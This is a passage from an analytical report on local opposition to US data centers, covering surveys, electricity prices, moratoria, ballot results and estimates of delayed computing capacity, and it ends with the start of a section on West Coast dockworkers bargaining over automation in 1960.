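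Data centers typically bring only small local gains in jobs and taxes, according to Miklian (2026) in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, and public officials often give away some of the tax revenue. Miklian notes that state and local governments have often paid companies incentives to choose locations the companies had already chosen.

### Electricity bills

Higher bills are the easiest complaint to check. In the YouGov survey, 66% of people expected a data center to raise electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centers modestly lowered the average price households paid from 2015 to 2024.

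New demand can lower electricity prices because much of a power bill covers fixed costs, such as wires. If a utility spends $100 million a year on wires and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that spending. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the wires can carry the extra power, the charge falls to 8 cents. But extra demand also pushes prices up, because grid operators have to run more expensive power plants to meet it. Household prices fall only if the first effect is larger.

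Watten and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%, after adjusting for population and economic output. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would distort a simple comparison between states. To avoid this problem, the researchers needed a factor that affects where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan had assigned to each state, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways.

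This estimate assumes that the highway plan affected power prices only through data centers, which is hard to prove. The estimated fall in prices was half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone. Two of the three researchers also work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Simpler comparisons between states, which do not use the highways, found little or no effect on prices. It therefore seems safer to conclude that data centers did not raise household prices than that they lowered them. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, prices rose about as much as the national average.

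Household electricity bills rose from 2021 to 2024 while companies were building data centers in many places, and people could easily have connected the two. Average electricity prices rose 5.2% a year over that period, roughly in line with inflation.

The later years could be different. Watten and colleagues warn that gas turbines are on backorder, transformers are scarce, and utilities may build for data centers that never open, leaving other customers to pay. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen in Texas if developers completed 371 announced projects by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about two-thirds of it from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges.

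For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is $16.40 more on the monthly bill. In a poll reported by E&E News, a rise of $10 a month halved support for a local data center. The Texas figure is a projection, and developers may never build many of the announced projects. The increase also depends on policy. Zhou and colleagues found that allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut it to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, while leaving data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. So people were probably wrong to blame data centers for their bills through 2024, but their fears about later bills are reasonable.

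Bills may also matter less to people's opinions than the public debate suggests. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the YouGov survey, found that the link between expecting higher prices and opposing a data center shrank by about half once he accounted for people's other beliefs. Their expectations for their community's quality of life were nearly three times as important as anything else he measured, though I would be cautious about that comparison.

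People who dislike the idea of a data center will probably say it would make life worse, so their answers about quality of life partly restate the opposition those answers are supposed to explain.

### Water and noise

In Gallup's April survey, 18% of opponents mentioned data centers' use of water when explaining their opposition, the same share that mentioned their use of energy. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found that "water" was among the most common words that opponents in both parties used.

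The complaint about water use is harder to check, because companies do not report the water use of individual data centers consistently. Amazon publishes an average for its data centers worldwide of 0.12 liters withdrawn per kilowatt-hour of computing load. At that rate, equipment drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would take about 290,000 liters a day, roughly as much as 250 American households. That is a modest amount for most towns, but residents can't use a company-wide average to work out how much the data center next to them will take, or whether their local supply is large enough.

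How much water a data center uses depends largely on its cooling system. Closed-loop and air-cooled systems need little or no new water, but they can use more electricity than evaporative cooling, which consumes water. A developer that agrees to use less water may therefore make the electricity problem slightly worse.

In a March 2026 survey by Caltech, only 5% of respondents called noise their major concern, compared with 27% for water use and 12% for groundwater contamination. But national surveys poorly measure a nuisance that only the nearest neighbors can hear, and those neighbors may be the most likely to attend a public hearing.

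### Secrecy and distrust

Residents often hear about a data center late. Miklian describes developers taking options on land and negotiating over infrastructure and tax incentives in confidence, before any public announcement. In Oregon, companies and officials negotiated incentives, power supply and land use in one process, which helped make the project seem already decided. Where there is little local news, residents may not hear of a project for months.

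Secrecy is also a common complaint online. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with 102,328 comments, and used a language model to sort the posts by stance. It classed 31% as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as neither. The posts against drew about 8.5 times as many comments as the posts in favor.

Koyama and colleagues then grouped the opposing posts by argument. The largest group, at 43%, was about water and electricity, followed by secrecy and disputed approvals at 34%. Another 13% contained political demands, such as a pause in construction, and 8% were about who would profit and who would pay.

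In one of the posts about secrecy, a writer in Canada complained that provincial agencies in New Brunswick had been encouraging a 400-megawatt data center in Lorneville since 2024, while the power company was warning that the province could run out of electricity. The writer objected both to the power use and to officials who seemed to be telling residents one thing and developers another.

The Reddit study is better evidence of what opponents argue about than of how many there are. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and the sorting rules counted a news report of a town rejecting a data center as a post against data centers. The four groups also shared much of their vocabulary. Still, secrecy ranked high without a pollster suggesting it, and most surveys don't offer it as an answer.

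Distrust makes each of the other complaints harder to settle. In the Global Strategy Group poll, the share of voters who trusted AI companies to look out for them when data centers are built was 27 points lower than the share who did not. The same gap was minus 18 points for technology companies in general and plus 11 for local elected officials. Garimella, drawing on reporting by the journalist Jasmine Sun, describes residents who refused to believe anything a company told them about cooling, jobs or taxes. When companies offered more money, residents assumed there was a catch.

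The National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. People may be less willing to take money from a company they distrust than their survey answers suggest.

### The building or the AI inside it

Michigan candidate Abdul El-Sayed complained that towns would give up power and water so that someone else could "ask meaningless questions and queries to your ChatGPT". He was objecting partly to the data centers themselves and partly to what they are used for, and pollsters have tried to separate the two objections.

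In a Public First poll, 42% of people supported building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed it. For training AI models, 31% supported it and 33% opposed it. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) used a randomized experiment to compare data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concluded that people judge those other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry.

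Ansolabehere had reached the opposite conclusion from the YouGov survey, that people judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. Both conclusions could have been right at the time. In November 2025, data centers scored a little below car factories and well above petrochemical plants. By the following summer they had become a national political issue, and people may have begun to associate them much more closely with AI.

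Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition to local data centers, but the Annenberg surveys show that it cannot be the whole cause. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition rose by 12 points, while the public's expectations of AI hardly changed. People who use AI a lot are much less negative about it, yet 60% of them objected to local data centers, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. That gap should be larger if the rise came from people starting to connect a steady dislike of AI with data centers.

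Living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views, according to a Pew finding reported by Axios. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, although Fortune (2026) cited a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Garimella concludes that the opposition is not ordinary "not in my backyard" sentiment.

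Many polls ask about a data center near the respondent, so even a person who lives 200 miles from the nearest one may object only to having one nearby. Asking the same people about both their own community and the whole country helps separate local objections from general ones. Global Strategy Group did this in April 2026 and found that 44% opposed data centers in their community, but only 34% opposed building them in the United States. If everyone who opposed them nationally also opposed them locally, about three in four local opponents objected to data centers anywhere in the country, and the rest objected only to having one nearby.

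In rural counties that had already fought over a data center, 46% of people viewed data centers unfavorably, compared with 35% of all voters. Views in counties with existing or planned data centers were close to the average. Living through a dispute seems to matter more than living near a data center, though counties that are already hostile are also more likely to have disputes.

### The industry's case and places that accept data centers

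The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* blames opposition to data centers on misinformation and social panic. It points to Loudoun County, Virginia, which had the largest concentration of data centers before the AI boom and is one of the richest counties in the country. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, compares data centers to the highways that made cars useful, and warns that the country will lose investment and become less competitive if it blocks them.

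The evidence on bills through 2024 supports the industry, and Loudoun shows that a prosperous place can host data centers for decades, but it accepted them before people associated them with AI. Some of the industry's favorite surveys are similarly dated. The cooling company Modine's *Data Center Neighborhood Survey Report* found that in 2025, 21% of people were fine with a data center less than a mile from home and another 26% with one up to a mile away. Those results are close to Heatmap Pro's from August 2025 but far from its results a year later.

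Europeans may be more accepting. An opinion piece in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics cited a survey in which 64% of people across Europe were willing to have a data center in their community. People who lived near one were more positive than others, but also more likely to mention its energy use and ugliness. A global survey by Public First, cited in ITIF's release, also found much less support in the United States than elsewhere.

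But European acceptance has limits. Koyama and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rone that found nine major topics of concern in Dutch regional newspapers and in interviews with politicians and activists. In Koyama and colleagues' own study, the friendlier Reddit posts described projects with a benefit that residents could feel, such as a data center the size of a washing machine that heats a public swimming pool in Devon, England, and Finnish towns that warm homes with waste heat. It is much harder to win local support for a huge AI training campus by offering to heat a pool.

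### Which predictions held

Attitudes to data centers match the research on mines in several ways. People complain most about the environment, but many of their complaints stem from distrust and secrecy. Benefits to the wider world persuade few people to accept a project nearby. When Public First asked about land with no other viable use, 49% of people preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center.

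The evidence only partly supports the prediction that giving residents a credible say would reduce opposition more than promising jobs. Promises of jobs do seem weak. The Rainey Center found that voters said they became more supportive after hearing about community benefits, including jobs, but people often overstate how far an argument has moved them. The bigger gap in the evidence is that these polls tested the effects of prices, purposes and benefits, but not of how much say residents would have.

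Nearly half of Americans strongly oppose having a data center in their area, and most of the opponents don't know of one near their home. This opposition is stronger and less concentrated among neighbors than experience with mining suggested it would be, since conflicts over mines are most intense where people depend on the land and water at risk.

The prediction that most proposals will meet no organized opposition depends on what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. In Verasight's survey, only a minority said they would do nothing if a data center came to their town. McAdam and Boudet found a much less active public around American energy projects, but the survey responses are so far only stated intentions.

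## How far local refusal slows data center construction

By October 2026, local governments in the United States had adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions on data centers, 534 of them that year, according to Miklian. Many people who told pollsters they would resist a data center evidently meant it. But a restriction slows AI only if it stops a data center that the developer would otherwise have finished and cannot build elsewhere. The evidence that this is happening on a large scale is much weaker than the number of restrictions suggests.

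### From a land option to a working data center

A developer first looks for land with enough power and a fiber-optic connection. It takes an option on the land, which is a right to buy it later at an agreed price, and asks the utility whether the grid can supply the site. It also begins confidential talks with local officials. Residents cannot yet fight the project, although their council may already have closed the whole area to data centers.

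A data center project normally becomes public when the developer announces it or applies for permission to build. The city or county government then decides whether to allow it on that site, and can deny the application, rewrite its zoning rules to exclude data centers, or declare a moratorium. Large projects often also need permits from a state environmental agency, such as one for the exhaust from backup generators, and the agency can refuse or delay them.

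States can also intervene when data centers seek to connect to the grid. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers, reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects. In September he also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits.

Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. By the time it starts, the developer has bought land, signed contracts and received permits that give it rights under the rules in force when they were issued. A council can still argue about the terms, but it has mostly lost the power to refuse the project. Mining companies are in a similar position once they have built a mine.

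Voters can overrule their officials at several of these steps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that voters in Edgewater, Florida, chose in November 2026 to write a data center ban into their city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. A recall gives officials elsewhere a strong reason to hesitate before approving a data center, though it does not cancel an approval already granted.

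A local restriction can fail to stop the project that prompted it. On March 3, 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The pause covered only applications filed after that date, which gave residents some influence over future data centers. Two projects that some residents wanted to stop, including one by the AI cloud company Nebius, were already in permitting and could continue under the old rules.

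### When and where councils act

Miklian built an inventory of 2,191 data center projects from four public sources and matched it to the 603 restrictions that governments in 445 of the country's 3,222 counties had adopted since January 2017. A county counts as having a restriction if any government in it, even a single town, has adopted one. Most of the restrictions were still in force, with 502 active and 46 extended. Another 30 had been replaced by other restrictions, 19 had expired, and six had been rescinded.

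Most of the counties that adopted a restriction had no data center project on record.

| Projects on record when the county first adopted a restriction | Counties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None at any time | 256 | 57.5% |
| At least one, announced by then | 147 | 33.0% |
| Dates too unclear to tell | 33 | 7.4% |
| Only projects announced later | 9 | 2.0% |

Counties with a recorded project were still more likely to have adopted a restriction, at about 27% compared with 10% of those without. Counties without projects make up the majority of those with restrictions only because there are far more of them.

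Some of these councils were reacting to developers' activity in neighboring communities. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months after developers approached nearby communities. Officials in an Arkansas county cited limits on the local water supply when they adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031. Because developers negotiate in confidence, some counties with no project on record may have had an unannounced one.

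Where developers did announce a project, councils that adopted restrictions tended to do so quickly. Miklian found 33 first restrictions in the six months beginning with the month of a county's first announcement, nine in the next six months and twelve in the year after that. In a typical month, about one county in 1,000 adopts its first restriction. In the first six months, the monthly rate was higher by 1.76 percentage points, or nearly 18 more counties per 1,000.

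Of the 164 counties that Miklian followed for five months after the month of a data center announcement, 21 adopted a restriction, or about one in eight. This fits the prediction, based on energy projects, that most proposals would not meet organized opposition, but it doesn't confirm it, because residents can organize without persuading a council to adopt a restriction.

Counties where journalists had reported on a project by the time it entered the public record adopted restrictions at almost the same rate as other counties. Journalists provided this early coverage in 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer. In 15 counties, reporters gave the date of a coming hearing or vote, with a median of 12 days' notice, and residents took part in 11 of them. News reports seem to help residents attend meetings but not to make councils more likely to side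 with them.

Restrictions may also spread from place to place. In 54 monthly observations of counties, a neighboring county where the same opposition group worked had recently adopted its first restriction. The observed county adopted a restriction in five of those cases, a far higher rate than usual. After Miklian adjusted for other differences, the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

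Two cases in Iowa show why it is hard to prove that one local government copied another's pause. Linn County paused new data center applications, Iowa Public Radio reported it, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo adopted a pause too. But Waterloo residents had their own reason to press for one. They had learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

### Whether early restrictions stop construction

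Miklian compared construction across 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. By October 2026, developers had started building 388 of these, cancelled 95, and done neither with the other 415. A government in the county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement for 110 of the projects. Developers had started building 18 of those 110 (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

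Most of that difference comes from when developers announced the projects. They announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so they had had at most ten months to break ground on those. If restrictions had no effect, and developers had started 60% of older projects and 10% of those announced in 2026, a group like the 110, with 78% of its projects from 2026, would show 21% started. A group with only 20% from 2026 would show 50%. That gap is similar to the real one.

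Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size. The difference shrank to 7.9 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a reduction of 16.8 points to an increase of 2.0. Early restrictions may have prevented many construction starts, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

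If the 7.9-point estimate were exactly right, about 24% of the 110 projects would have started without the restrictions, compared with the 16% that did. The restrictions would then have cut starts by about a third, which would matter a lot to the towns concerned, but that is only about nine projects in a sample of 898. Some of those nine may have started since.

The comparison has errors in both directions. A city's restriction doesn't apply in the rest of its county, and some restrictions exempt the project in question. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but let a Nebius project already under review continue, and that project still counts as one of the 110. Such errors would hide some of the real effect.

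The cancellations are weaker evidence that restrictions work than the totals suggest. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22%), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9%), but the restriction clearly came before the cancellation in only eight of the 24 cases. In six, both fell in the same month, and in ten the cancellation came first, so the restriction could not have ended the project. Some of these developers may have run out of money or failed to get power.

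Miklian expected early restrictions to go with fewer construction starts where residents had organized beforehand, but found the opposite. Among projects with early restrictions, developers had started 17 of the 71 in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction and one of the 39 in counties without any. After adjustment, projects in the counties with opposition were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than projects without an early restriction, while those in the counties without opposition were 20.2 points less likely. The interval for the difference between the two groups is 6.7 to 31.1 points, which excludes zero.

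This need not mean that protest backfires. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but that a moratorium on new applications comes too late to stop a project whose developer has already filed. Recorded protest would then be a sign that a project was already well advanced. A council that acts without pressure may also already be hostile to data centers and ready to use its other powers against them.

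The records of opposition are also poor. When language models checked the sources behind 100 entries in the main tracker of opposition groups, they found that the sources fully documented the named group in only seven entries and partly documented it in ten. Some of the 39 projects in counties without recorded protest may have faced unrecorded protests.

Miklian concludes that residents are more likely to succeed if they act within six months. The evidence shows that councils usually act within six months, but it doesn't show that acting later works less well. When Miklian tried windows of three, nine and twelve months, the estimated differences in construction were negative but too uncertain to exclude zero, as with the six-month window. Acting early is still sensible, mainly because permits are hard to undo.

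Of the 71 projects with both recorded opposition and an early restriction, 14 (20%) had been cancelled by October 2026. This is at the bottom of the range that research on mines and fossil fuels would predict, a fifth to a third, but that range also counts suspensions and long delays. The projects are also recent, so more of them may fail.

### The November 2026 ballots

Data centers lost almost everywhere that councils put the question to voters or residents forced a vote. Miklian identified 42 ballot questions about data centers in 39 places on November 3, 2026. Opponents of data centers won all of them, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

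In the 32 binding votes, voters approved all 26 proposals for bans, moratoria or conditions on developers and rejected all six that would have allowed a project or an arrangement with a developer. Four of those six were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The other ten votes were advisory, and seven of them were on whether to endorse data center development. The results hardly depended on party, since about three-quarters of the places had voted Republican in 2024.

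News organizations' counts differ slightly from Miklian's. Stanciuc, using figures from Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. Harwood is probably missing from Miklian's list of 42 because Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers. The lists must differ in other ways too, since Miklian's covers only eight states.

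Either count would be very unusual for a contested local issue. But someone in these places had cared enough to put a data center question on the ballot, so the results do not show how a typical county would vote. They do show that opponents can turn the opposition people express in polls into a binding vote. The quiet communities that McAdam and Boudet studied now look like a poor guide to places where data centers have become a public issue.

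### New York's moratorium

A state can block data centers across a much larger area than a local council can. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring of 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill. New York then became the first state to impose one on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped the state's environmental agency from granting certain permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more.

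*New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that the pause has no fixed end date. Hochul has described it as lasting about a year, but it ends when a state department finishes reviewing how data centers affect the grid, water, air and host communities, so a delay in the review would extend the pause.

The order leaves several ways around it. It covers only discretionary permits, which the agency may grant or refuse on its own judgment, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead. So can a project whose state application was complete before July 14. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own AI research consortium.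 Developers can also avoid the order by planning a data center just below 50 megawatts.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. It would set the threshold for a large data center at 20 megawatts, require public hearings on individual projects, and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Hochul's office called the bill complicated and said an order was faster. The bill is more lenient than the order for some projects, because it would exempt those already under construction, whereas exemption under the order depends only on whether the state application was complete.

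The review's slow pace has annoyed its supporters. The state's utility regulator published a draft of what it would study on September 17. *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment*, a New York State Senate press release, says that 56 legislators asked for a longer comment period and hearings across the state. In November the environmental law group Earthjustice asked for another technical conference, complaining that the only one so far was based mostly on the assumption that fossil fuels would power the data centers, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026).

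The moratorium was still in force in early December. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the stricter bill was on its way to the governor's desk. Environmental groups and many upstate residents were urging her to sign it.

It is uncertain how much computing the order has held up. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. As of May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, but requests cost much less than buildings, and developers abandon many of them. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes that the state had not attracted the biggest data centers in the first place. New York therefore gave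 up less by refusing the industry than it would have if more of the construction had been headed there.

### What the trackers count

The most widely quoted figures on stopped projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells the full reports. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

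Another tracker, Relae, counts only projects that community opposition stopped. It counted 16 such projects, totaling $64 billion, in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites an older count by the publication Heatmap, which recorded two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

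| Source | Period | Projects | Announced value or size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Denied, banned or withdrawn |

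The totals for the three quarters of 2026 add up to $262 billion, but that sum is not a reliable measure of how much data center construction opposition has stopped. "Delayed" can mean a hearing postponed by a month, and "blocked" can mean a denial that the developer appeals. The same project may also appear more than once. Suppose a council delays a $10 billion project in the first quarter and denies it in the second, and the developer withdraws it in the third and then builds it in the next county. The sum would include $30 billion for a data center that was built.

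News reports often blur these categories further. Fortune (2026) described Data Center Watch's first 75 projects as "delayed or cancelled", although the tracker had called them blocked or delayed. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) values all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. That must be a mistake, since Relae's total for a single quarter was more than 200 times as large.

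The fall from 75 projects to 45 to 16 does not show that opposition is fading, because the last figure comes from a different tracker with a stricter definition. By that definition, cancellations more than doubled in a year. The number of opposition groups, however, seems to have leveled off. Data Center Watch counted 396 at the end of 2025, 833 in its next report and 843 in the one after, across every state except Hawaii.

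The 45 projects in the second quarter were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The group probably doesn't track every large proposal, because it tends to hear about a project when somebody is fighting it. Catalogs of mining conflicts have the same problem. If the group did track every large proposal, the share would imply that communities have far more power over AI developers than they have had over mining companies.

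### Where refused projects go

Even perfectly accurate counts of blocked projects would overstate the effect on AI, because a developer can move a refused project elsewhere, which delays the industry but doesn't stop the project. The largest gap in the evidence is how often developers do this. Miklian writes that communities have stopped or relocated hundreds of projects, but he did not follow refused developers to their next site, and he notes that only longer follow-up can separate abandoned projects from moved ones.

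Relocation also affects bargaining. A company can usually press officials who want its investment by threatening to build in the next county. The threat doesn't work on residents who want the company gone. Miklian argues that it is therefore weaker for data centers than for factories, whose jobs give residents a reason to keep them. The developer's bargaining position then depends on finding another place that will accept it.

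A developer refused in one place might need to move just a few miles, because about 86% of American counties had no recorded restriction in October 2026, and many restrictions elsewhere cover a single city or township and last only months. The new site still needs power, water and cable, which rules out many locations, and starting again means another round of negotiations and permits. Officials may also be quicker to refuse a project that they know another town has turned away.

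Some of the most suitable places for data centers are becoming less welcoming. In September 2026, even the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the industry's favorite success story, voted to pause new data center applications, according to a headline in the trade publication DCD. Data Center Watch has begun to record campaigns against data centers in Europe, Australia and South Africa, so moving abroad may not always avoid opposition.

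A developer can also wait. Google kept its land options in Luxembourg while its proposed data center there stayed suspended for years. Projects like this are neither built nor cancelled, and a tracker can list them as blocked, delayed or still planned with about equal accuracy.

Relocation also determines which communities end up with the data centers. Homeowners with time to attend hearings have more influence over land use than their neighbors, and people in places with few news outlets are less likely to hear of a project early. If refused projects move to communities less able to refuse them, opposition could change where AI developers build much more than how much they build.

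### What refusals cost in computing power

Local opponents have stopped only a small share of the data center capacity planned in the United States. According to CIO Dive, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the project pipeline at 241 gigawatts, more than double its size a year earlier, with about a third under active development. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that 25 projects totaling at least 4.7 gigawatts were cancelled in 2025. That equals about 2% of the whole pipeline, or 6% of the capacity under active development.

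Cancellations have risen since then. If Relae's figure of 16 cancellations in one quarter held for a year, and the projects were the same average size as in 2025, the annual loss would be about 12 gigawatts, or 15% of the 80 gigawatts under active development. This rough estimate probably overstates the lost computing, because it assumes that no developer relocates and the pipeline may have grown beyond 80 gigawatts.

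Dollar figures are less useful for this purpose because a project's announced value covers several years of construction and sometimes phases that nobody will build. Companies worldwide spent more than $700 billion on data centers in 2025 and were on course to pass $1 trillion in 2026. Relae's $64 billion equals about a quarter of three months' spending at the 2026 rate, but it would not all have been spent in three months. Announced value also doesn't reliably indicate a project's size. Meta's project in Piqua has a price of $1 billion for up to 1.4 gigawatts, while the average project on Relae's list cost $4 billion.

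Many planned data centers would be late even without local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be delayed. Up to 11 gigawatts had been announced but showed no sign of construction. The causes included limited power, shortages of grid equipment, and community opposition.

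The research firm SemiAnalysis has attacked similar claims about American data centers, arguing that careless analysts treat press releases as real projects and misunderstand construction schedules. It agrees that delays and cancellations happen, but it correctly predicted that other projects would finish on time. If many announced projects were never serious, blocking one of those does very little to slow construction.

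The effect of a refusal also depends on the supply of chips and grid connections. A developer needs both chips and sites with power to run them, so the scarcer of the two limits its computing capacity. Suppose a developer will receive enough chips next year to fill 8 gigawatts of data centers and has sites ready for 10. If communities refuse 1 gigawatt of those sites, it loses no capacity. If it has sites for only 8, it loses the full gigawatt until it finds a replacement site. Local refusal therefore matters most when sites with power are scarce. Wood Mackenzie's analysts reported that waits for grid connections were already pushing developers from new projects toward existing ones in late 2025.

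If data center capacity doubles every *T* months and local refusals permanently remove a share *f* of it, the industry reaches any given level of capacity *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) months later than it otherwise would. With a doubling time of 12 months, chosen only for illustration, losing 5% of capacity delays the industry by about one month, and losing 15% delays it by just under three. If capacity doubled every two years, the delays would be twice as long. Better chips could make up some of the lost time, since they do more computing with the same power.

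Local refusal has probably slowed the growth of American computing power by weeks or a few months. It may have had almost no effect if most refused projects moved elsewhere. Nobody has measured the effect directly, and a count of cancellations misses any slowdown from the delays that Data Center Watch counts.

A few large states could change this estimate more than hundreds of counties have. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs calculated after the November elections that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If all of that capacity disappeared, the same formula would give a delay of about ten months. However, restrictions are usually much milder than bans, and some projects would move.

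Texas matters most. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passes new laws on electricity, water, air and property rights, and the legislative session in which they could pass runs until mid-2027. One site under construction there, Nexus Hubbard, has a planned capacity of 6.4 gigawatts, mostly to serve Anthropic. That is more than the 4.7 gigawatts recorded for all 25 projects cancelled nationwide in 2025.

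## How workers bargain over automation

AI developers still need customers once a data center is built, and many of the customers they hope for are employers whose staff may not want the product. Those staff can strike, or negotiate a contract that restricts the use of a machine or makes it expensive. They can refuse to work with an AI system, or to supply the scripts, voices and images that developers would train it on. In some countries they can also use dismissal law, which may require an employer to show that a job has really disappeared before dismissing the worker who held it.

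Unions often negotiate over what an employer must give in return for bringing in a machine, as dockworkers on the West Coast of the United States did in 1960. Few unions try to keep a machine out permanently.

### The dockworkers who sold their work rules

Until 1960, work rules on the West Coast docks limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once and set how many men had to work each ship. Some rules made longshoremen handle the same goods more than once. The rules protected jobs, partly by making machines less worthwhile.

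The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) gave up many of these rules because its leaders doubted they could defend them much longer. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the leaders thought small-scale resistance would eventually lead to a showdown in which other unions and the government would give them little help. Their members also wanted pensions and health benefits. So from 1958 to 1960, the union negotiated a price for the rules with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers.

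ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) reproduces the agreement's terms. Employers could change their methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they didn't need. They could bring machines into a ship's hold and take out an equal number of men, as long as four stayed. When they introduced a new method, they had to discuss crew sizes with the union, but the employers' numbers applied while any dispute went through the grievance procedure. The union kept the right to object to unsafe loads and an exhausting pace of work.

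In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would pay for retirement and other benefits and guarantee a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced the work available. The guarantee would not apply if a weak economy reduced the cargo, and would shrink if the fund ran short.

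The guarantee also covered only "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so it excluded future recruits. If 1,000 men had the guarantee and 50 retired or died each year, the employers would owe it to only 750 men after five years. They could then run the docks with a quarter fewer workers without breaking it.

The employers also bought labor peace. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, roughly their entire daily contribution.

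FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, nearly seven times the size of the fund. Longshoremen at the time got higher wages, job security and better pensions. Air Freight News reports that trade from Asia multiplied container traffic on the West Coast in the 1960s, so the labor needed per ton could fall faster than total employment.

The longer-term losses fell mostly on people the employers had not yet hired. At one terminal in Long Beach, California, autonomous trucks and cranes now do the work of human operators. Employers were still using the 1960 agreement as a precedent almost 60 years later. When a company wanted to automate a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote to the port that modernization had long been a hallmark of the West Coast waterfront, and called the agreement a landmark.

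### The East and Gulf Coast ports

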